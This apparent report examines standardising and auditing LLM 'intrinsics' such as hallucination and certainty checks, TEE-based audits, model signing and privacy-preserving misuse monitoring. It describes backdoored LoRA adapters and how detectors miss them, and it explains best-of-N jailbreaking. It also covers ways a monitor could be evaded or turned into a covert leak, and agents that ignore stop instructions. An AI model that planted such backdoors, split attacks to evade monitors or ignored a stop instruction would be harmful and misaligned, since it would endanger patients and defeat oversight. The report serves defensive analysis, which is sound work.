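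Real mistakes are probably correlated because the drafts resemble each other, which would lower the figure. But each extra attempt gives an unsupported answer another chance to pass. The hospital could reduce the risk by running the answerability check first and limiting the number of attempts.

### Independent tests and other vendors

Nearly all the published figures on these functions come from IBM or its research partners. The AI bench's *Granite-Switch 4.1* (2026) praises the way IBM packages the adapters but does not test them. Onielfa's *Comparing RAG Evaluation Models* (2025) reports that Granite Guardian 3.1 differed from human judgement more often than REMi, a competing model, did. But Onielfa's company makes REMi, the tests were internal, and Granite Guardian 3.1 is an older classifier, separate from the 2026 adapters.

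Danilevsky and colleagues began by complaining that model providers had not agreed on an interface that developers could write RAG applications for. Providers still had not agreed on one in 2026. IBM experimented with query-rewriting adapters for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, in its *rag-intrinsics-lib*, but removed them before the first release.

Other developers have built similar functions with different interfaces. *Qwen2.5 7B query rewriter lora* rewrites questions with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and returns plain text. IBM's 2025 function returns JSON, a structured text format, with the new question in a named field. A program written for IBM's version would fail on the Qwen adapter's output because it lacks that field, even if the question had been rewritten perfectly.

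Even within IBM's range, a new model needs new adapters before the same calls will work. IBM's *Granite Core Library* lists adapters for Granite 4.0 Micro and the three sizes of Granite 4.1. It does not list any for the newer model in Replicate's *granite 4.2 8b*, so a hospital that wanted to upgrade would have to wait for IBM to release matching adapters or train its own.

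## Standardising and auditing intrinsics

Instead of waiting for IBM to release adapters for a newer model, the hospital could buy its support check from another company. The hospital's software would keep working only if the new check took the same inputs and returned the same kind of output as the old one. The new verdicts would also have to mean the same as the old ones for doctors to rely on them.

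### What two providers would have to agree on

Suppose providers A and B both sell a function called "hallucination check". They could differ in at least six ways, shown here with invented examples:

| To agree on | Provider A | Provider B | Result if the hospital switches from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output format | One verdict per answer | A score for each sentence | The hospital's software cannot read the result |
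| Meaning of the score | 0.9 means well supported | 0.9 means probably invented | Warnings appear on the wrong answers |
| Test set | Discharge letters | News articles | The hospital cannot compare the accuracy figures |
| Permitted error | Misses at most 10% of unsupported answers | Wrongly flags at most 10% of supported answers | More unsupported answers may get through |
| Version | Changes only when the customer agrees | Changes whenever B has a better one | The hospital's own tests go out of date |
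| Behaviour on failure | Returns an error | Returns "supported" | Unchecked answers look as if they passed |

The meaning of a score can be unclear even within one company's documentation. Danilevsky and colleagues describe the output of IBM's detector as a "hallucination risk range", but they instruct the model to give a "faithfulness score", and higher numbers mean more faithful text. A developer who read only the description might flag the highest-scoring sentences, which are the best supported.

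The same detector can also return "unanswerable" or "NA" instead of a number. "Unanswerable" means that a sentence indicates the documents don't answer the question, and "NA" means that the detector cannot judge the sentence, for example because it is very short. If the hospital's software treated "NA" as a pass, a reply such as "Yes, it is safe" might reach the doctor unchecked.

Accuracy figures depend heavily on the test set. IBM's answerability adapter recognised 68.0% of the unanswerable questions in SQuADRun, a set of single questions, and 89.3% of those in MT-RAG, the set of conversations described earlier. It recognised 37% when Danilevsky and colleagues tested it on part of MT-RAG with only five retrieved passages per question.

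A single accuracy figure also isn't enough to define the permitted error. If 5% of the model's answers are unsupported, a check that always returns "supported" is right 95% of the time but catches none of them. The providers would have to set two limits, one for unsupported answers missed and one for supported answers wrongly flagged.

A shared version number is useful only if it identifies a fixed release. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes how Google's "latest" names for its Gemini models point to the newest release. Google gives notice before changing the model a name points to. A hospital that used such a name to call its support check would have to retest the check after every notice.

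### Why a certainty score does not transfer

Even if two providers agreed on a format, a test set and everything else in the table, the hospital might not be able to swap one provider's certainty function for the other's. IBM's certainty adapter applies only to its own model's answers, because Danilevsky and colleagues regard certainty as "an intrinsic property of a model and its abilities".

Suppose model A answers 85 out of 100 questions about drug interactions correctly, and model B answers 65 correctly. Each provider's certainty function is accurate for its own model, returning 85% on these questions for A and 65% for B. A hospital replaces model A with model B but keeps A's certainty function because the formats match. The function may still return 85%. If it does, and the hospital's software shows a warning only when certainty is below 80%, doctors would receive 35 wrong answers in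 every 100 without a warning.

A standard could make the model part of the function's definition. Each call would name the model that wrote the answer, and the function would return an error for any model it had not been calibrated on. The definition would also have to state which kinds of question the score covers and how to decide whether an answer is correct. The hospital could then interpret both providers' scores the same way, but if it replaced the model, it would still have to replace the certainty function too.

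The support check avoids this difficulty, because it can judge any model's answers.

### The argument for a standard

The case for standardising intrinsics has four premises:

1. Many applications need the same few functions.
2. Developers waste effort when each provider defines those functions differently.
3. A written definition and a test can establish whether a new implementation does the same job as an old one.
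4. The functions are mature enough that fixing their definitions now would do more good than harm.

Query rewriting supports the first two premises, because the IBM and Qwen versions do the same job but return incompatible output. The third premise is plausible for the support check. It is also plausible for certainty if the definition names the model.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a standard could freeze functions that are still changing. IBM's library grew from five functions to twelve in about a year, and its certainty score has appeared in two formats. A standard written in 2025 might also have required the citation function's numbered sentences, which can prevent a server from reusing cached text.

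Danilevsky and colleagues argue that shared interfaces are inevitable, noting that microprocessors once had many incompatible instruction sets. Even if they are right about the long run, this doesn't show that providers should settle the definitions now. A support check is also harder to standardise than a processor instruction because it has no exact result.

Another objection is that a standard would favour whoever writes the tests. On answerability, IBM's adapter beat a version of Llama 2 7B on SQuADRun, with an overall F1 score of 77.4 against 71.8, but lost on MT-RAG, with 86.1 against 87.1, even though IBM wrote that test. A committee could have decided the winner by choosing one test over the other.

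Whoever writes the test knows the questions in advance, and published questions can end up in any developer's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

Both objections apply mainly to standard scores and pass marks, and much less to a common format for errors, version numbers and model names. Providers could adopt such a format while the functions are still changing. Each provider could then publish its own definition of the score, with results on several tests, including some it did not write.

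### Formats that providers already share

Several existing standards could carry a call to an intrinsic or describe its parts:

- **Schemas for structured output.** A schema lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of each one. Providers A and B could both follow a schema that requires a number between 0 and 1, even though their numbers have opposite meanings.
- **Shared response formats.** Many services copy the format of OpenAI's chat interface. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, uses it as the basis for signed responses, because so many providers already follow it or something close to it. OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software, has separate fields for the model a customer requested and the model that responded.
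- **The Model Context Protocol (MCP).** This is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools. Forough and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and hundreds of other providers have adopted it. A company could offer a support check through MCP, but the protocol doesn't define what "supported" means. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes adding a signed record to each tool request, which can name the selected model, the tool and the policy that applies.
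- **Bills of materials.** A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for listing the components of software, can also describe models. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers signed credentials for models, training data and outputs. Such a record could state which base model an adapter needs.

None of these is a cross-vendor standard for intrinsics. Providers can use them to agree on how to send a call or list its components, but not on what a hallucination check must detect or how often it may be wrong.

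The hospital therefore has to audit each function it buys. It needs to know whether the function works, whether the provider has installed the files that the auditor tested, and whether those files produced the verdict on a particular request.

### Does the function work?

To test the support check, an auditor needs answers that people have marked as supported or unsupported. Suppose the auditor has 950 supported answers and 50 unsupported ones, and the check flags 19 of the supported answers and 40 of the unsupported ones. It has caught 80% of the unsupported answers, and 40 of its 59 warnings, or 68%, are correct.

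The 80% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 50 answers. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Adding more supported answers wouldn't narrow that range, so the auditor should collect more unsupported ones.

A certainty function needs a test of calibration, which is how closely its scores match the share of answers that are correct. Suppose it gives 200 answers a score of 85%. If the function is well calibrated, about 170 of them should be correct. The number will vary by chance but should fall between 160 and 180 about 95% of the time, so 166 correct answers would be no cause for concern. If only 150 (75%) were correct, the function would be overconfident by about 10 percentage points.

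With 200 answers, the auditor can detect a gap of 10 points but not one of 2 points. If the score is the same, measuring the share of correct answers to within 2 points takes about 1,200 answers.

To summarise several scores in one figure, auditors often use the expected calibration error. This is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each score:

| Certainty score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap in percentage points |
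|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 |
| 55% | 100 | 57 | 57% | 2 |
| 25% | 100 | 31 | 31% | 6 |

The calibration error is (200 × 10 + 100 × 2 + 100 × 6) / 400, or 7 percentage points. IBM's adapter had an average error of 6.4 points on MMLU. Its error on its worst subject was 10 points, compared with 60 for the model without the adapter.

Good calibration on average can hide errors that matter to the hospital. Suppose 170 of the 200 answers that the function scored at 85% are correct. Of these, 120 answers are about general medicine, with 114 correct (95%), and 80 are about drug interactions, with 56 correct (70%). The function looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is overconfident by 15 points on drug interactions, which the doctor is asking about. The hospital therefore needs a test on the kinds of question its own doctors ask.

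Good calibration also doesn't make a score useful. If a model is right 75% of the time, a function that returns 75% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a doctor pick out the wrong answers.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

The provider may not want to give the auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want to give the provider the test questions, because the provider could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a TEE that both sides can check:

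1. The TEE starts from a published software image, creates a pair of encryption keys and proves by remote attestation which software it is running.
2. The provider encrypts the model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the code that marks the answers.
3. The TEE runs the test and releases one overall result. It also signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking code.
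4. The TEE publishes the statement in a transparency log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and its test result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect programs running on a CPU. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit in the enclave's memory, then ran it on 500 prompts from each of three tests. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU.

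Their summary lists the cost of enclave inference as 2.2 times that of ordinary CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the second figure actually compares an unprotected CPU with a GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. They expect confidential GPUs to be much cheaper for this purpose.

The design allows a provider to have a compressed copy audited and then serve the full model, with a signed statement proving that the copy was made from the full model. The statement doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and in the prototype the compressed copy scored 51.4% on MMLU while the full model scored 58.9%. An auditor of a support check should therefore test the version the hospital will use.

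Running the audit on several makers' TEEs would let customers choose which maker to trust. But Schnabl and colleagues note that this increases the risk of a leak, because one broken TEE would be enough to expose the model and the questions.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to confidential virtual machines with GPUs. It defines what the hardware should sign for each kind of operation, including training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference. For an evaluation, the signed record contains hashes of the model, its tokeniser, the test set and the result, with a report from the GPU.

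The paper reports less than 11% overhead for common operations in a prototype on Intel TDX with an H100, in addition to the overhead of the confidential machine itself. In its dataset tests, overhead is calculated as a percentage of the longer running time. If the 11% figure is calculated the same way, the slowdown could be about 12% compared with the same machine without the extra checks.

Hashing a large test set can be much slower if the data stays on an untrusted disk, because the software must hash each record as it reads it. One data-processing job took 60% longer this way, but only 0.4% longer when the software first loaded everything into protected memory. A few thousand marked answers about medicines would easily fit in memory.

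*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies TEEs and attestation to the use of AI in assessing grant applications.

### A test of Gemini inside an enclave

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues described what they believe was the first test to protect both one organisation's advanced proprietary model and another's secret benchmark. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used the small open model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

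In the new test, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on an H100 with Intel TDX in Google's cloud. The questions came from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests, and no model had processed them before. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the questions, then decrypted and marked the answers. The paper doesn't report the model's scores.

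Both sides had to bring code as well as data, and either side's code could have copied the other's secrets out of the enclave. The design therefore requires both sides to approve all the code before it runs. A company can still hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Google could not meet this condition because Gemini relies on the company's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the operating system inside the enclave, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

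AVERI wanted to hide the questions from Google, but Google owned the model and ran the data centre. Trask and colleagues say a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but the DDRop attack had already shown that this was possible on TDX machines. The test was a useful trial of the procedure, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to look at the questions.

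Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review limited the work more than computing costs did. The hospital might therefore find it easier to share the cost of one audit with other hospitals than to arrange its own.

### Is the file the approved one?

An audit result applies only to the files the auditor tested. The provider can sign those files so that the hospital, or software acting for it, can detect any later change. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the project's first full release in April 2025. According to OpenSSF, the release works with any model format and several kinds of key, and always produces signatures in the same format.

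Companies have made more progress on signing models than on defining intrinsics. OpenSSF lists contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, covers both models and tamper-proof records about them.

A valid signature isn't enough if the wrong person made it. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* checks that a particular signer signed the model and that a particular service confirmed the signer's identity, so the hospital has to know in advance who should have signed its support check.

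The signature should also cover the adapter's configuration file, not only its weights. If somebody edited that file so that the software reported "no" as "supported", they would reverse every verdict without changing the weights. Signatures on the original adapters also don't cover the combined model that Granite Switch produces, so someone has to test and sign that model as well.

Signing doesn't help if the adapter was already harmful when it was signed. An attacker can train an adapter to behave normally unless a certain word or phrase appears in the text. The hospital's support check, for example, could pass every ordinary test but always approve answers about one company's drug. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people share adapters online without established review, and that such behaviour is hard to find by looking at the weights.

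In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tried to detect tampering without running the model or knowing the trigger. Their software calculates 20 statistics from an adapter's weights, mostly measures of how strongly the changes are concentrated in a few directions. For each of three small models, they trained a simple classifier on 400 normal and 100 tampered adapters. Each classifier then correctly sorted all 50 normal and 50 tampered adapters in a new test.

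This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, even with no misses among 50 tampered adapters, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%. The training and test sets also used the same two kinds of trigger, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would not try to avoid their detector. The 2026 survey describes an attack designed to be harder to see in the weights. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector, caught none of the adapters made with this attack. A hospital can use such a scan to reject suspicious adapters, but it should not treat a clean result as approval.

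### Did the function run on this request?

The provider could skip the support check even if it has been tested and signed. For each call, the hospital needs evidence that covers the base model, the adapter, the template that formats the input and the decoding settings that control how the model picks its output.

The *PAL\*M* design covers some of these. Its record for a single inference contains hashes of the prompt, the model, the tokeniser and the response, but has no separate fields for an adapter or decoding settings. A provider could merge the adapter into the model before hashing it and put the settings in the measured software. The hospital would then need documentation of which model and settings each hash represents.

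With Granite Switch, the record must also cover the complete input, including the control token that selects the adapter, as well as the documents the hospital sent.

Attestation is also not yet available for many hosted models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered TEE-protected inference through its API, although both companies sell TEEs for customers' own software.

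A cryptographic proof could replace the hardware evidence. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the provider commit in advance to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. The provider can then prove that an answer is consistent with all of these while keeping them secret. Creating a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 7.5 minutes on a GPU, and checking a proof of the same size took about 0.01 seconds on a CPU. Song had not finished proving that this fast version keeps the weights secret.

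By default, a response can pass the proof if fewer than half of its tokens break the rule, which is a particular problem for short outputs. Suppose the support check returns 12 tokens of JSON, only one of which carries the verdict. A provider that ran the whole check and then changed "unsupported" to "supported" would have altered about 8% of the tokens, so the proof could still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would not catch this change either, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work. Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee because a provider that makes them has already done the computation, but in the support check they could put a patient at risk.

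Signed responses take much less computation but prove less. With *AEX*, the provider adds a signature that links the customer's request to the response. If an intermediary alters either one without permission, the signature becomes invalid. If the provider's own software adds instructions to the request, the provider can include a second hash for the changed version. Guan states that the signature does not prove which weights ran, that there were no hidden prompts, or that the answer is true. A dishonest provider could sign "supported" without running the check.

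### A receipt for one support check

Schmalbach examined the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving programs in April 2026. Several reported some details of how they handled a request, such as the service tier or the model selected, but none gave customers a portable record of the full route for each answer. He proposes a "route receipt", which is not an agreed standard, with required fields for the time, any fallback to another model and whether the request finished.

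*EigenAI* (2026) fixes the software, GPU type, decoding settings and random seed in a signed request. The operator returns a signed receipt with hashes of the request and the output. Anyone with the same setup and permission to see the request can run it again and should get exactly the same result.

A receipt for the hospital could combine these ideas with attestation. Suppose the model has said that the antibiotic is safe to take with the patient's blood thinner, and the hospital asks for a support check. The values below are invented.

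| Field | Value | What the hospital does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and hospital's random number | 24 November 2026, 14:03; 8f31… | Confirms that the receipt is not an old one |
| Function and version | Support check 2.1 | Looks up the published definition |
| Hash of the request as sent | 51ac… | Compares it with the answer and three documents it sent |
| Hash of the complete model input | c07d… | Keeps it so that an auditor can check what the provider added |
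| Hash of the base model | 2be9… | Compares it with the audit report |
| Hash of the adapter | 94f0… | Compares it with the audit report and the signed file |
| Hash of the template and configuration | d318… | Compares it with the audit report |
| Decoding settings | Most likely token; two permitted outputs | Confirms that they match those in the audit |
| Output | "Unsupported" | Warns the doctor |
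| Completion status | Finished; no text cut off | Rejects the verdict if a document was shortened |
| Audit report | Hash a66b…; result and test set | Checks how often the function is wrong |
| Hardware evidence | Reports from the CPU and GPU | Checks that approved software ran in a TEE |
| Signature | Made with a key created inside the TEE | Detects changes to any other field |

The signing key must appear in the hardware evidence. Otherwise, a provider could attach a genuine hardware report to a receipt written elsewhere. The approved software must also compute the hashes itself rather than copy them from a list the operator supplies.

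If all these checks succeed, the hospital has good evidence that the tested function returned "unsupported" for this answer and these documents. It still doesn't know that the verdict is correct. The audit report gives an error rate for a set of test answers, and the answer to the doctor's question may be harder to classify than those. The documents could also be wrong. If the blood results belong to another patient, the function could correctly classify a dangerous answer as supported by them.

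The receipt is no more trustworthy than the hardware that produces it. An operator that extracted an attestation key with an attack such as TEE.fail could fill in every field and sign a false verdict. For some requests, the hospital could also ask for a cryptographic proof.

A provider could also run the check several times and return only the receipt it preferred. Rerunning is less useful if the model always chooses the most likely token, although rounding errors could still change a close verdict. The approved software could prevent reruns by rejecting any request it had already processed, provided the operator could not reset its record of past requests.

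A check that is never run leaves no receipt. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which concerns AI agents that use tools, the software issues exactly one signed receipt per call and keeps a complete list of the receipts. The hospital could keep a similar list of its answers and refuse to show any answer without a matching receipt.

The receipts could reveal information about patients, because a hash doesn't hide text that someone can guess. If every request used the same form with only the patient's name and drug changed, a person with the receipt could hash each likely combination until one matched. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to the request before hashing and keeping that number out of the receipt. It would give the number only to an auditor who needed to check the original text.

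## Detecting misuse when the provider cannot read prompts

A provider that can't read the hospital's prompts also can't read the prompts of a thief who has stolen the hospital's account credentials. Privacy and safety therefore seem to conflict:

1. Some serious misuse shows only across many requests.
2. To find it, the provider has to examine the content of requests over time.
3. To examine content, the provider's staff need access to it.
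4. Strong privacy therefore rules out strong monitoring.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 rests on the first two steps. In August, OpenAI previewed a system meant to show that staff don't need access, and Anthropic announced a similar one two weeks later.

### Misuse spread over many requests

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect the repeated attempts.

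Other examples involve longer operations. Anthropic described an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). OpenAI is also concerned about agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop. These accounts come from the companies that want to do the monitoring, and they don't show how often single-request filters fail. But best-of-N jailbreaking alone shows that some misuse is easier to see across several requests than in one.

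The provider doesn't always need the content of prompts to detect misuse. It could catch many best-of-N attacks by counting blocked requests per account, and a sudden change in an account's traffic might expose a stolen credential. It could also score each request for signs of misuse on arrival, then keep the score and delete the text.

Scores don't help much when an attacker splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. A question about a software flaw on Monday and one about a company's network on Thursday might both score close to zero. To connect them, the monitor needs the text or a detailed summary, and the summary could be almost as sensitive as the text.

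It isn't clear how long the monitor needs to keep the text. In The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff says unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days. That supports keeping data for some time, but not necessarily for a month. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic has never argued for 30 days in particular.

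### Anthropic's 30-day rule

By November 2026, the rule covered versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It also applies when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, an approved reviewer can open it, and Anthropic says a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

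Many customers objected to any outside reviewer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Letting Anthropic store their data would also have required some customers to notify their own clients and change contracts. In a report quoted by Metz, Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

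Anthropic later let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications until a replacement was ready. Its real-time filters still checked each request. This exception suggests that Anthropic considered the added risk acceptable for these customers, at least temporarily.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. The system uses software to examine related requests together, so that staff don't have to read them. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) keep the text on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option for it to store the text for them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

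When the software finds a possible risk, OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. To appeal, the customer investigates in its own systems and may choose to send OpenAI relevant information. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that the software discards the content after analysis and keeps only narrowly defined abuse signals.

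OpenAI keeps its existing exception to zero data retention (ZDR) for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Staff review these images because US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases. If a hospital sends clinical photographs of children, a false alarm could therefore lead to a reviewer seeing a patient's image.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September, but it doesn't appear to have published one by late November. The rollout began in September, but only for a small group of companies, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Without the paper, outsiders don't know where the monitoring software runs or how it obtains the customer's keys.

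OpenAI's preview of Private Safety Processing weakens the claim that staff need access to customers' text to detect misuse, but it doesn't show that the text is secret from OpenAI. A program that can read text can also copy it, so the customer's privacy depends on who controls the program. OpenAI's separate Private Inference project addresses that problem, but the preview doesn't mention a trusted execution environment or remote attestation.

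### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. Under EFS, the hospital would keep the required 30 days of text in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, would scan the stored text and create a "Safety Case" when it found a suspicious pattern. Each case would include the type of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged conversations (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). The hospital's security team would review the conversations and report back to Anthropic.

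The hospital's staff could not read the stored safety records directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). To review a case, they would need their own copy of the conversation or a tool that opens the record. The records can include the model's reasoning, which Anthropic may want to hide to make distillation harder.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
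|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted at OpenAI under a planned option |
| What the AI company receives after a flag | Approved reviewers may read the conversation | An alert and monitoring metadata | A category and a severity |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, which may share evidence with OpenAI |
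| Position in late November 2026 | In force | Public beta | Limited rollout |

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's equivalent service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. This keeps the text away from Anthropic, but the hospital still has to trust the cloud company.

The hospital would also have to check which features the arrangement covers. If it uploaded its three documents through Anthropic's Files API, they would fall outside EFS, and Anthropic would keep them until the hospital deleted them or they expired. If the hospital managed its own encryption key, it would lose structured outputs on these models, according to Anthropic. Its support check, which needs a fixed output format, might then have to run on a different model.

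Anthropic's documentation also says the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under a ZDR arrangement. It doesn't explain how this applies to EFS, where the text is supposed to stay with the customer. The hospital should settle this in its contract.

### How a check could release only a category and severity

Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a summary of a talk by an OpenAI engineer, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support safety checks without routine human access. The summary doesn't give a detailed design, but the methods described earlier could be combined like this:

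1. After each conversation, the inference software encrypts the text and writes it to the hospital's storage.
2. A monitoring program starts inside a TEE and, after attestation, receives the hospital's key from a key broker.
3. The program decrypts recent conversations inside the TEE and examines them together.
4. A small output program accepts only results from a fixed list, such as "cyber attack, high". It sends the result to the AI company and a fuller alert to the hospital.
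5. The monitoring program erases the text and the key from memory.

The output program provides most of the protection. The classifier can read every conversation, but it cannot send out a sentence from any of them because sentences aren't on the list of allowed outputs. The TEE also has to block every other way for data to leave, including error messages and logs.

This design creates a privacy risk that ordinary ZDR avoids, because somebody has to store the conversations and the monitor decrypts many of them at once. An attacker who broke into the TEE with a method such as DDRop might get weeks of patient records instead of only the requests in progress.

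### How much a short signal reveals

Suppose the output program can report eight categories at three severity levels, or "nothing found". That makes 25 possible results, so each result carries at most log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. If the monitor reports every 15 minutes, it can release at most about 446 bits a day, enough for roughly 56 characters of text.

An honest monitor would reveal much less, because nearly all its reports would be "nothing found". But a dishonest one could encode a patient's name and diagnosis in its reports within a day. Limiting the monitor to one report a day would make the leak much slower, but would also delay warnings about real attacks.

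Even an honest signal can reveal sensitive information, because the AI company knows what it means, which customer triggered it and when. If only one laboratory at the hospital works with dangerous pathogens, "biological weapons, high" points to a handful of people. A flag on a law firm's account might suggest that one of its clients is dealing with a cyber attack.

### False alarms that the provider cannot review

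Suppose the hospital's staff accounts have 100,000 conversations a month, one of which is a thief's. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would produce about 100 false alarms a month and at most one true alarm. Hospital staff have ordinary reasons to ask about poisons, overdoses and infectious diseases, so a real monitor might do worse.

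An AI company that received only the labels could not tell which alarm was correct. If it suspended the account over a false alarm, doctors would lose the service, but if it ignored the alarms, it might miss the thief. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

Appealing is hard for an innocent customer such as a hospital. The best evidence that a conversation was harmless is the conversation itself, which the hospital may not be allowed to share. The hospital could remove the patient's details first, but OpenAI would then have to trust that it hadn't removed anything important.

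Anthropic accepts that human review still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, and EFS gives that job to the customer. This works well for stolen credentials, because the hospital wants to catch the thief and knows what its staff normally do. But if the customer is the attacker, it could dismiss every case as a false alarm. Anthropic would still receive the alerts and could notice that they kept coming, but it couldn't read the text to check whether the misuse was real. This makes it more important to check customers before admitting them to such a scheme.

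Attacks across several customers are even harder to detect. If a thief used credentials from ten hospitals, each hospital's storage would hold only part of the attack, perhaps too little to trigger an alert. Neither company's announcement explains how its monitor would connect these parts without combining the customers' text.

Safety teams would also learn less about new attacks. If Anthropic had seen only a category and a severity, it could not have learned how the agents in its September report divided up their work. The company could test its monitor on invented conversations or on real ones that customers agreed to share, but these might not resemble the next attack.

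### Whether customers can tell which check is running

Large customers have mostly asked who holds the data and who may look at it. Those quoted in Anthropic's announcement liked keeping the logs themselves while Anthropic ran the detection. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, the security chief of Abridge, a healthcare company, praised OpenAI's willingness to listen. These statements show that the arrangements meet a commercial need, but they come from companies that helped shape the arrangements and aren't independent tests of the privacy claims. They also don't represent everyone who uses these models. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

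Privacy advocates raised a broader objection in 2021 to Apple's plan to check iPhone photos for known child abuse images. Once a company builds a system to search private material for one purpose, it can change what the system looks for, or a government can force it to. A monitor for cyber attacks could start searching for a journalist's sources without any visible change to the service.

Attestation would partly answer this objection by letting the hospital refuse to release its key to an unapproved program. But the provider has a good reason to keep the classifier secret, because attackers could practise evading a published copy. As a compromise, the provider could publish the code that handles keys and output, but only a hash of the classifier. The hospital could then confirm that every customer had the same classifier and that the classifier could send out only permitted labels.

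The hash wouldn't show what the classifier looks for. A hidden classifier could flag messages about a journalist's sources and label them "cyber attack, low". An independent auditor could test it inside a TEE, much as AVERI tested Gemini, but might not test the topic that triggers it. Customers who reviewed their own alerts might also notice a strange pattern.

Software updates make this harder, and Tetali lists them as an open problem. Safety teams need to change the monitor quickly when they discover a new attack, and every change produces a new measurement. If the hospital approves each release automatically, a harmful version could reach its records before anyone examines it, but if it waits for an audit, the old monitor may miss the attack that prompted the update.
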